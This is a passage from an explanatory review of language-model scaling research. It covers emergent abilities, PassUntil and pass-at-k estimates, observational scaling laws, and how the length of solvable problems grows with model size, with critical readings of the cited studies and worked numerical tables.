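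Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, looked for changes inside larger models by comparing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Anderson recorded each model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, for every question, then counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation between questions. For legal questions, the count fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one. It stayed at 501 for mathematics and barely changed for science (237 and 235). For programming, it fell from 115 to 92, and the states formed more distinct clusters.

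Anderson concludes that scale reorganises legal reasoning and leaves mathematical and scientific reasoning largely unchanged, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The count uses the model's state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it describes how the model represents the question.

The count of 501 is also suspicious because it appears three times, for law in the small model and for mathematics in both models. This would happen if the software calculated only 500 directions and returned 501 whenever those weren't enough. The methods section mentions no such limit, but in the same three cases the study reports a ratio of 9.82 between this count and a similar one within single answers. That ratio is 501 divided by 51, which a limit of 50 on the second count would produce. If the counts were limited in this way, the representation of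 mathematics could have changed a great deal between the two models without affecting the result.

Anderson calls the change in the legal domain a phase transition, but acknowledges that two model sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth one. The study also didn't compare the models' accuracy, so it can't show whether the domains with larger internal changes had larger gains in accuracy.

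### What the artefact account still explains

All-or-nothing scoring remains the best explanation for the jumps in exact-match arithmetic and on the Persian questions, and it probably explains much of the threshold on GSM8K. It is unclear how many other reported jumps it explains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* says that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with high breakthroughness remain emergent, citing Schaeffer and colleagues. That figure seems to come from subtracting Schaeffer and colleagues' 92% from 100%, but the 92% is the share of listed cases with all-or-nothing metrics, not the share that are artefacts.

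The account doesn't explain why the probability of the correct option on MMLU stays flat and then rises, or why identical small models split into successes and failures under a continuous metric. It also can't predict where a curve will bend, since a smooth metric may be just as flat as accuracy below the threshold.

Still, the clearest discontinuities come from very small models and from a theoretical analysis of a simple network. For large models, the best evidence is a bend in the performance curve on exams that test knowledge as well as reasoning. A stronger test would use a reasoning task with a continuous metric, closely spaced model sizes and several training runs at each size. None of these studies met all of these conditions with large language models.

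## Do success rates on code and mathematics accelerate when they are measured finely?

A model that solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. With one attempt at each of 164 such problems, it has about a 0.2% chance of solving any of them. A larger model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is right a hundred times as often, but it still has an 85% chance of scoring zero. If the next model scores 5%, the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

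### Sampling until an answer passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured these low rates with a method they call PassUntil. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the model keeps trying until r answers have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

PassUntil score = r / K

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. If r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%. They capped attempts at 100,000 for most tasks and 10,000 for programming problems.

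PassUntil estimates the chance that a model's answer is fully correct, so it avoids the dispute over partial credit. The probability that a model assigns to one reference solution can't replace this estimate, because many different programs solve the same problem. PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

The estimates are too high on average, because sampling always stops just after a success. With r = 2, the estimate of a very low rate averages nearly twice the true rate, and with r = 1 the bias is larger. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias when r is 2 or more. With r = 2, the error mostly cancels when comparing two low rates, since both estimates average roughly double the true rates.

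Luck also matters more at such low rates. One test asks for the name of a film described in emojis, and some titles are common words, such as "it". Small models produced these titles by chance about as often as large ones, so Hu and colleagues removed those titles.

### Which tasks followed a regular law?

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. Each covered seven sizes from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They compared the measured success rates with this formula:

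Success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

This is the exact-match formula from the "mirage" debate, with the answer's length absorbed into the constant c. It implies that each doubling of model size N reduces −ln(success rate) by the same percentage.

Results on three tests followed the formula closely: HumanEval, the 164 programming problems of Chen and colleagues; Date Understanding, which tests reasoning about dates; and Emoji Movie, the film test that researchers often cite as an example of an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the largest model. They first fitted one curve to each whole test, then a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they used the loss on the reference answers.

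| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Predicted from one curve | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the first row, where the question-by-question prediction was within 0.05% of the actual value. That was partly luck, because the same method was off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19% on the other rows. These are also short-range forecasts, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, they show that an ability can improve predictably while an ordinary test would record almost nothing.

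### Tasks that improved faster than the law allows

Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on some of the eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks from BIG-Bench, none of which is a programming task. Each task gives the model four examples of an odd rule and asks it to apply the rule to a new case. One rule rewrites the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another just repeats a list of letters.

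On five of the eight tasks, larger models improved faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". It is a stricter condition than acceleration on a log scale, as these invented success rates show:

| Doublings of model size | Slower and slower | Regular law | Accelerated emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.31% | 0.034% |
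| 2 | 9.1% | 3.6% | 0.82% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Under the regular law, each doubling cuts −ln(success rate) by the same 42%, yet the gains in percentage points grow from 0.3 to 3.3 to 11.1. In the last column, the cuts also grow, from 20% to 40% to 60%. Someone who fitted the regular law to that column's first two rates would forecast 0.6% for the largest model, when its rate is 14.7%.

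The evidence for accelerated emergence is limited because it comes from at most seven model sizes, none above 2.45 billion parameters, and 20 questions per task. Only the date task improved very smoothly. On the three tasks that didn't show the pattern, the smallest models often failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve. Hu and colleagues fitted the curves after seeing all the results and did not try to predict a larger model's score.

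### What could make improvement speed up?

A common explanation for emergent abilities is that a task has several steps and the model must get all of them right. This can produce a steep rise on an ordinary graph, but Hu and colleagues prove that it can't produce accelerated emergence if each step follows the regular law.

To see why, suppose an answer needs two steps. One contributes 8 to −ln(success rate) and falls by 75% with each doubling of model size, while the other contributes 2 and falls by only 10%. The total goes from 10 to 3.8 to about 2.1, so the first doubling cuts it by 62% and the second by 44%. The decline slows because the step that improves slowly makes up a growing share of the total.

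Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits, groups of components that each solve the task in a different way. Suppose a crude method starts at 8 and falls by 10% with each doubling, while a more general method starts at 20 and halves each time. If the model always uses the method with the lower value, its values are 8, 7.2, 5 and 2.5. The reductions grow from 10% to 31% to 50% because the general method takes over at the second doubling.

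A curve that blends two such circuits fit the results better than the regular law did. But it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, so a closer fit to at most seven points was likely anyway. Nobody looked for the circuits inside the models, and Hu and colleagues call their own test of the idea superficial.

Averaging over questions could also create the pattern. Suppose −ln(success rate) starts at 5 for half the questions and 20 for the other half, and halves with each doubling of model size. After two doublings the average success rate is 15%, and it then rises to 31%, 51% and 70%. Over the last three doublings, −ln(average) falls by 39%, 43% and 46%, which looks like accelerated emergence even though every question follows the regular law. Hu and colleagues assumed that difficulty varied little within each task. This explanation works only at fairly high success rates, because at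 lower ones the same mixture makes improvement seem to slow.

### Many attempts at each mathematics problem

A related measure is pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If s out of n attempts succeed, the estimate is

pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten attempts succeed, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

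Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this measure on mathematics. They tested the eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several points in training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, with results for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The main analysis, on GSM8K, fitted this formula:

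−ln(pass-at-k) = E + B / C^α

C is training compute, and E is a floor that more compute cannot remove. With few attempts, the exponent α was about 0.12, so ten times the compute cut the removable part by about 24%. With many attempts, α rose to about 0.375, and the same increase cut it by 58%. The floor E fell from about 2 to zero. Taken literally, a floor of 2 would mean that no model in this series could solve more than 13.5% of problems, however much compute it used, while a floor of zero sets no such limit.

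Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways to predict the scores of the largest, fully trained model from cheaper ones:

| Predictor | Fit to all the results | Forecast of the largest model | Training compute needed for stable coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosest | Slightly worse with few attempts | Within about a hundredth of the target's |
| Parameters and training tokens | Tighter | About as good as the others | Within about a hundredth of the target's |
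| Probability given to reference solutions | Tighter | Slightly worse with many attempts | As little as a hundred-thousandth of the target's |

No predictor was clearly the most accurate. The reference-solution formula had by far the most stable coefficients, but applying it to a model that doesn't exist yet requires a forecast of the probability that the model will assign to those solutions. All the models came from one fairly old family, so the exponents may not hold for other families.

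The number of attempts also matters because a benchmark mixes easy and very hard questions. For a single question, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Improvement over a whole benchmark is slower and follows a power law, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes to a long tail of extremely hard questions. If a model solves half the questions on 10% of attempts and the rest on 0.01%, it will solve about 50% of the questions with 100 attempts at each and 82% with 10,000.

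Reference solutions can also reveal differences between models that almost never succeed. Patel, Reddy and colleagues note in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) that small models can have indistinguishable scores on hard reasoning tests. They gave each model solutions written by stronger models and recorded, for instance, how often the next token was among its top guesses. This takes one pass through each solution instead of thousands of attempts.

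A combination of such measures ranked 18 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, much better than their loss on general text did. Its average rank correlation with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss. The correlations were 0.73 and 0.37 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.78 and 0.25 on USACO, a programming competition. Patel and colleagues also used these measures to forecast a model's accuracy later in its training run, at up to 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute.

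### Predicting accuracy directly from the training budget

Other forecasts use accuracy itself, without thousands of attempts or reference solutions. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They tested them on twelve benchmarks and fitted the formula

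−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

This has the same form as the regular law, with compute C in place of size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero. They rejected a simpler power law for accuracy itself because it can only flatten as compute grows, whereas some measured curves bent upward before flattening.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They also tried a more flexible curve whose slope can change at one point. These were the average errors:

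| Benchmark | Simple formula | Curve with a change of slope |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 5.6 points | 8.1 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| LBPP (harder programming) | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| All twelve benchmarks | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

If scores on word problems or programming had a sudden break in this range, the flexible curve should have predicted them better. It did so only on LBPP, where scores were so low that an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score. Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy was less accurate than either direct method, with an average error above 4 points, because errors in the two stages compounded.

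But the fits excluded every model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. This made them steadier, but it also removed the low scores where an unexpected rise would begin. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. They also found that scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance when they trained models on a general web collection instead of a mixture that included those subjects.

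Krajewski and colleagues extended the formula to repeated attempts at programming problems. On HumanEval, extra attempts reduced −ln(pass-at-k) by a larger percentage for models trained with more compute.

### Smooth curves across many model families

A single model family usually has too few sizes to show the shape of a steep rise. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pooled 77 publicly available models from 21 families instead of training new ones.

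Model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's standard benchmark results in three combined scores, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. One score represented general ability, and the others mainly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each family, the general score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on a new task from the combined scores.

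They applied the method to four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. In the pooled data, accuracy followed smooth S-shaped curves. Curves fitted only to weaker models often predicted where accuracy would start to rise sharply in stronger ones, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance.

They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well, and this test gives stronger evidence than a curve fitted to known results. The same approach predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models on GSM8K.

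The horizontal axis of these curves is ability on other tests, so they don't measure the effect of size directly. A smooth curve shows mainly that a supposedly emergent ability improves along with more ordinary ones. Forecasts that used compute alone were much worse.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of training compute, after all further training. An S-shaped curve predicted later models' scores at least as well as a more flexible one. On four of six benchmarks the curve stayed nearly the same from one period to the next, but on hard mathematics problems it kept moving up. A curve fitted to older models can therefore underestimate newer ones in mathematics, even at the same compute.

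### Why did another study find so little regularity?

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, improved predictably, but they defined "predictably" more strictly than the studies above, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They looked for a straight-line relationship between loss and task score after a simple transformation. They counted scores that started flat, rose abruptly and levelled off as irregular "breakthrough" scaling, although Ruan and colleagues would try to fit an S-shaped curve to them. Lourie and colleagues also sorted the tasks by informal descriptions instead of a numerical test.

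The 46 tasks also differ from mathematics and programming tests in that, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, none required the model to generate its own answer. The 39% is therefore weak evidence about how often success on code or mathematics scales predictably.

The study's evidence on what changes a trend applies more widely. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of published results on ten shared tasks and found clearly different trends on three. The studies behind those results used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task because one version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

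Even the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

The regular curves for code and mathematics come mostly from studies that kept the training data and method fixed, so forecasts based on them may fail when a developer changes either.

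### Is success ever superlinear in model size?

At very low success rates it can be. Hu and colleagues give the success rates for an easy and a hard HumanEval problem:

| Parameters | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 109 million | 5.1% | 0% |
| 241 million | 35.1% | 0% |
| 499 million | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 892 million | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.54 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

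On the easy problem, tripling the model size from 36 to 109 million parameters multiplied the success rate by almost 14. The next step multiplied the size by 2.2 and the success rate by nearly 7. Both increases are clearly superlinear, although the larger models also had more training data. In later steps, the success rate never grew by as large a factor as size.

Success on the hard problem also grew faster than model size over the last two steps, by factors of 3 and 4.3 while size less than doubled each time, but this could easily be due to chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1 in 1,600, which suggests that the three rates behind these factors came from just 1, 3 and 13 successes.

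The fits of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics grows faster than compute only while the success rate is below about 0.003% with one attempt per problem, or about 7% with 10,000 attempts. If training data grow in proportion to model size, doubling the size quadruples the compute, so success can grow faster than size up to about 0.2% and 26%, respectively. Anyone who tests a model once per problem would rarely notice superlinear growth, because it would end before the score reached 1%.

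These limits depend on the chosen formula. An ordinary S-shaped curve in log-odds, like those of Ruan and colleagues, is superlinear at low scores only if the odds of success grow faster than model size. Many S-shaped curves are too shallow to meet this condition.

Most of the steep rises in these studies are the lower or middle part of an S-shaped curve. The main exceptions are the five tasks with accelerated emergence, whose rises were steeper than the regular law allows. None of the five involves programming or ordinary mathematics.

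It can also be hard to tell which part of the curve a set of results comes from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies models given extra training on mathematics and code through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It fits a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the models' scores against the logarithm of the compute used in that training. Both matched the scores well over the range used for fitting. Beyond that range, the straight line predicted scores better for some models and tests, and the S-shaped curve did for others.

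## How does the hardest solvable problem grow with model size?

Unlike a percentage score, the length of the longest problem a model can solve has no upper limit, so it is a better test of superlinear growth. If one model can reliably add 20 numbers and another can add 200, both will get nearly full marks on sums of 10 numbers, but the second can handle problems ten times as long.

### Making the same task longer

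Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured ability this way in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made these by training smaller existing models to imitate R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The models performed four tasks. The addition task is to sum n whole numbers between 0 and 100. The brackets task is to decide whether a string of n brackets of three types is properly nested. The parity task is to decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The index task is to find the number at a given position in a list of n numbers. Each model attempted 100 random problems at each of 12 lengths, from 2 items to 500. The models could reason before answering, but an answer counted as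 wrong if the reasoning was unfinished after 75,000 tokens.

For each model, success fell with problem length n roughly as

Chance of success = f + (s − f) × exp(−n / ν)

Here s is the chance of solving a problem of almost no length, f is the floor the chance approaches on very long problems, and ν (nu) is a characteristic length. Each time n increases by ν, the part of the chance above the floor shrinks to 37% of its previous value. For a model that always solves tiny problems and never solves huge ones, success drops to 50% when n is about 70% of ν.

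Laber and colleagues then modelled ν as a power of model size. On addition, the exponent was 0.69 (a factor of about 1.61 per doubling of size), with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. These are the estimates for each model:

| Parameters | Characteristic length (numbers to add) | Growth in size from previous model | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26.4 | – | – |
| 7 billion | 67 | 4.7 times | 2.5 times |
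| 14 billion | 131 | 2.0 times | 1.96 times |
| 32 billion | 212 | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 70 billion | 363.5 | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |

The length always grows by a smaller factor than the model, although the two factors are close between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Over the whole range, the model grows 47-fold and the length 14-fold.

### Does mixing model families distort the exponent?

The four smaller models started as Qwen models, but the largest started as one of Meta's Llama models, which divide text into tokens differently. Laber and colleagues list this as a possible source of error.

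For addition, including the Llama model makes little difference. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of model size and characteristic length has a slope of 0.69, both for all five models and for the four Qwen models alone. Extending the Qwen line to 70 billion parameters gives a characteristic length of about 368, almost the same as the Llama model's 364.

Those results use the recommended temperature of 0.6, where temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Leaving out the Llama model raises the slope from 0.69 to 0.74 at a temperature of 0.4, and from 0.70 to 0.72 at 0.8. All of these slopes are well below 1. But four models are too few to estimate the exponent precisely, and all of them learned to imitate the same teacher, so models trained in other ways may have a different exponent.

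### Weaker growth on the other tasks

The other three tasks give lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Characteristic length at 1.5 and 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.85 | 26 and 364 |
| Index | 0.52 | 0.19 to 0.86 | 75 and 679 |
| Parity | 0.25 | −0.07 to 0.57 | 25 and 103 |
| Brackets | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.30 | 27 and 34 |

Laber and colleagues fitted two versions of the formula, one with the same floor f for every model and one with a separate floor for each. The table uses whichever version better predicted results left out of the fit. The choice greatly affects the exponents for parity and brackets, which both rise to 0.69 with a shared floor.

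Guessing explains the difference on brackets. The answer is either true or false, so a guess is right half the time. On very long strings, the larger models got about half the answers right, while the smaller ones often gave no answer and scored close to zero. If the formula uses a shared floor, the larger models' lucky guesses look like an ability to handle long strings. With separate floors, the characteristic length hardly changes with size. The same thing probably happens on parity, which also has two possible answers.

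The index results are erratic. The characteristic length falls from 615 at 14 billion parameters to 287 at 32 billion, then rises to 679 at 70 billion. Two of those values exceed the length of the longest lists tested. Even so, with the better-fitting version of the formula, the whole 95% interval is below 1 for every task at every temperature.

Doubling the length of a problem made the average correct answer between about 33% and 85% longer, depending on the task and the model, but larger models didn't consistently give shorter answers to problems of the same length. On sums of about 118 numbers, the fitted average length was roughly 3,400 tokens at 7 billion parameters, 11,700 at 14 billion, 4,500 at 32 billion and 9,000 at 70 billion. Laber and colleagues suggest that each problem requires a certain number of operations whatever the model's size, and that training rewards correct answers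 but not short ones.

They also offer two possible reasons for the sublinear growth in length. A model may need more width or depth to combine information across a long problem, and these grow more slowly than the parameter count. In a typical transformer, doubling both width and the number of layers multiplies the parameters by about eight. Alternatively, long problems may require several abilities, and the one that improves most slowly may limit the length of problem a model can solve.

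### From accuracy per step to problem length

Success should fall exponentially with length if every item gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what this implies for the length of solvable problems. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

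H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the same multiplication of probabilities that makes exact-match scores rise steeply, but solved for length instead of score. At a success rate of 50%, it gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When errors are rare, H is approximately 0.69 / (1 − p), so length is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising p by only half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, halves the error rate, which doubles the length. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts every length to about a third but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

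The effect of model size follows directly. If the error rate falls as a power of size N, so that 1 − p = c / N^a, then

H ≈ (0.69 / c) × N^a

Length grows with the same exponent a. It is superlinear in size only if a is greater than 1, which means that doubling the model must cut its error rate by more than half. These are the results for a model that starts with a 1% error rate and a length of 69 steps:

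| Exponent a | Error rate after doubling the size | Length after doubling | Length after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.95% | 73 | 82 |
| 0.69 | 0.62% | 111 | 339 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 138 | 693 |
| 1.5 | 0.35% | 196 | 2,192 |

The first exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues' results for loss on ordinary text, and the second from addition in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The exponents implied by GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, 0.78 and 0.93, are also below 1. Small differences in accuracy matter on long problems, but growth is superlinear only if the error rate falls fast enough.

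The approximation is less accurate when errors are common. For example, halving the error rate from 50% to 25% more than doubles the length, from 1 step to 2.4. The length can therefore grow faster than model size even if the exponent is a little below 1, but only while the model can manage just a few steps.

### Keeping a running total

To measure how long a task real models can carry out, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

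All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but larger models kept the total right for longer. A single-step test would have missed most of this difference. Even for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

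Sinha and colleagues write that the gains from size "do not seem diminishing", but they declined to fit a scaling law because no family had more than four sizes. Their results don't point to superlinear growth. The largest Qwen3 model is eight times the size of the smallest and lasted at most 15 turns. For the number of turns to have grown more than eightfold, the smallest model would have had to fail more than half the time on the first turn. That is unlikely, because the researchers chose a task on which even models with 4 billion parameters could be accurate.

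Comparisons between neighbouring sizes are less reliable. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model often wrote its working inside the space for the answer, which counted as a mistake. This lowered its score and would exaggerate the next larger model's advantage.

In further tests, models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total. Taking a majority vote among several answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model helped only slightly, so the advantage of larger models can't come only from averaging out random slips.

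Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were right, but they too were less accurate if some were wrong. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect.

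Self-conditioning matters for long tasks in which a model can recover from its mistakes. It can't explain the short lengths in the main experiment, because each run ended at its first mistake, so the model had no earlier mistakes to imitate. Some of the early decline must have another cause, such as the growing amount of text the model has to track.

Reasoning before answering made a larger difference than size when models received many words in one turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably handle four words, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, handled more than 100. Among models that reasoned, larger ones still consistently completed more turns when they received ten words per turn.

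### When length doesn't measure difficulty

Longer problems aren't always harder. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested models on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The model must choose true or false for each variable so that every rule in a list holds. Each rule names three conditions and holds if at least one of them is met.

Random puzzles are hardest when they have about 4.27 rules for each variable. With fewer rules, they usually have many solutions. With far more, showing that no solution exists becomes easier, so adding rules can make a puzzle longer but easier. Accuracy followed this pattern for models such as GPT-4o, falling to roughly 10% in the hard region and rising on either side. R1 did much better. Hazra and colleagues conclude that a puzzle's inherent hardness explains failures better than its size does.

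Problem length is therefore a good measure of ability only on tasks where longer problems are reliably harder, such as adding a list of numbers. Comparing ability across many kinds of questions requires another measure of difficulty.

### Ability on a scale of difficulty

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and the rating instructions include example tasks for every level.

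A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To isolate one kind of demand, the researchers left out questions that were more demanding on another scale. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. On the knowledge scales, level 4 corresponds to undergraduate education and level 5 to graduate education or beyond, according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

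Zhou and colleagues plotted ability against size for five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and for the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models based on Qwen. In both families, ability rose less from the second-largest model to the largest than it had between smaller models, on nearly all the ability scales. They call this a clear diminishing return.

Unequal steps could produce such a pattern, since the last Llama step multiplies the size by 4.5 and the one before it by 8.2. The models' accuracy on the whole set of questions provides a rough check:

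| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: 1, 3, 11, 90, 405 | 21.6%, 37.8%, 46.3%, 64.5%, 68.3% | 34, 15, 20, 6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen: 1.5, 7, 14, 32 | 35.3%, 55.5%, 69.8%, 74.8% | 30, 48, 14 |

The last gain is still the smallest in both families after this adjustment, and also when measured in log-odds. There are too many questions for chance in their selection to explain this. But the largest Llama model comes from version 3.1 and the other four from version 3.2, so it differs from them in more than size.

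Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size, while training to reason before answering clearly improved logical and quantitative reasoning. This fits the large difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on the running-total task.

The scales are weak at the top because no question is rated above 5. The estimate of a very strong model's ability therefore depends on how often it fails questions that are too easy for it. This affects the strongest models more than the largest Llama model, whose ability in natural science is still within the rated range.

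### Are returns diminishing or not?

Laber and colleagues conclude that larger models bring diminishing returns, while Sinha and colleagues argue that diminishing returns can be an illusion. They are mostly using different measures. The addition results for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models show how much the answer depends on that choice. If each number to add is one step and the floor is zero, the characteristic lengths imply an accuracy of 96.3% per number for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest. The gains then look like this:

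| Measure of improvement | From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | From 32 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per number | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Characteristic length, per extra billion parameters | 7.4 numbers | 4.0 numbers |
| Characteristic length, per tenfold increase in size | 61 numbers | 446 numbers |

Accuracy per step levels off while the length of the longest solvable problem keeps growing, a pattern Sinha and colleagues say is possible. Length grows sublinearly with model size, so each extra billion parameters adds less length than the one before, which is what Laber and colleagues mean by diminishing returns. But each tenfold increase in size adds far more length than the last, so length curves upward when size is plotted on a log scale.

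The slowdown that Zhou and colleagues found is a stronger claim because their levels are roughly logarithmic. Their Volume scale rates how long a competent person would need for a task. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* explains that each level means about ten times as much human time, except at the lower end. If the human time of the tasks a model can manage grew as a power of model size, each tenfold increase in size would add the same number of levels. An exponent of 0.69 would add 0.69 levels each time, and superlinear growth would require more than one. If each tenfold increase added fewer levels than the last, the exponent would be falling.

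The evidence for a falling exponent is limited, partly because two of the studies used the same four Qwen-based models. On addition, the exponent drops from 0.97 between 7 and 14 billion parameters to 0.58 between 14 and 32 billion. On index, the 32-billion-parameter model does worse than the 14-billion one. The small gain between these two models on the ability scales may therefore reflect the models themselves more than a general limit on the benefit of size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model supports this explanation on addition, where the exponent rises again to 0.69 between 32 and 70 billion.

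## Does the answer change when scale is counted in compute, data or loss?

Most of the growth rates so far are relative to the number of parameters. But data and compute usually grow with model size, so a score can grow faster than size but more slowly than compute.

### When data grow with size

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should increase size and data in equal proportion. Their estimate of the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, and a later check of their method suggested 25, according to Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND becomes

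C ≈ 120N²

Doubling the size therefore quadruples the compute. If a score grows as N^p, it grows as C^(p/2), so it is superlinear in compute only if p is greater than 2.

| Exponent in size, p | Score multiplies by, when size doubles | Score multiplies by, when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1.61 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1.58 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

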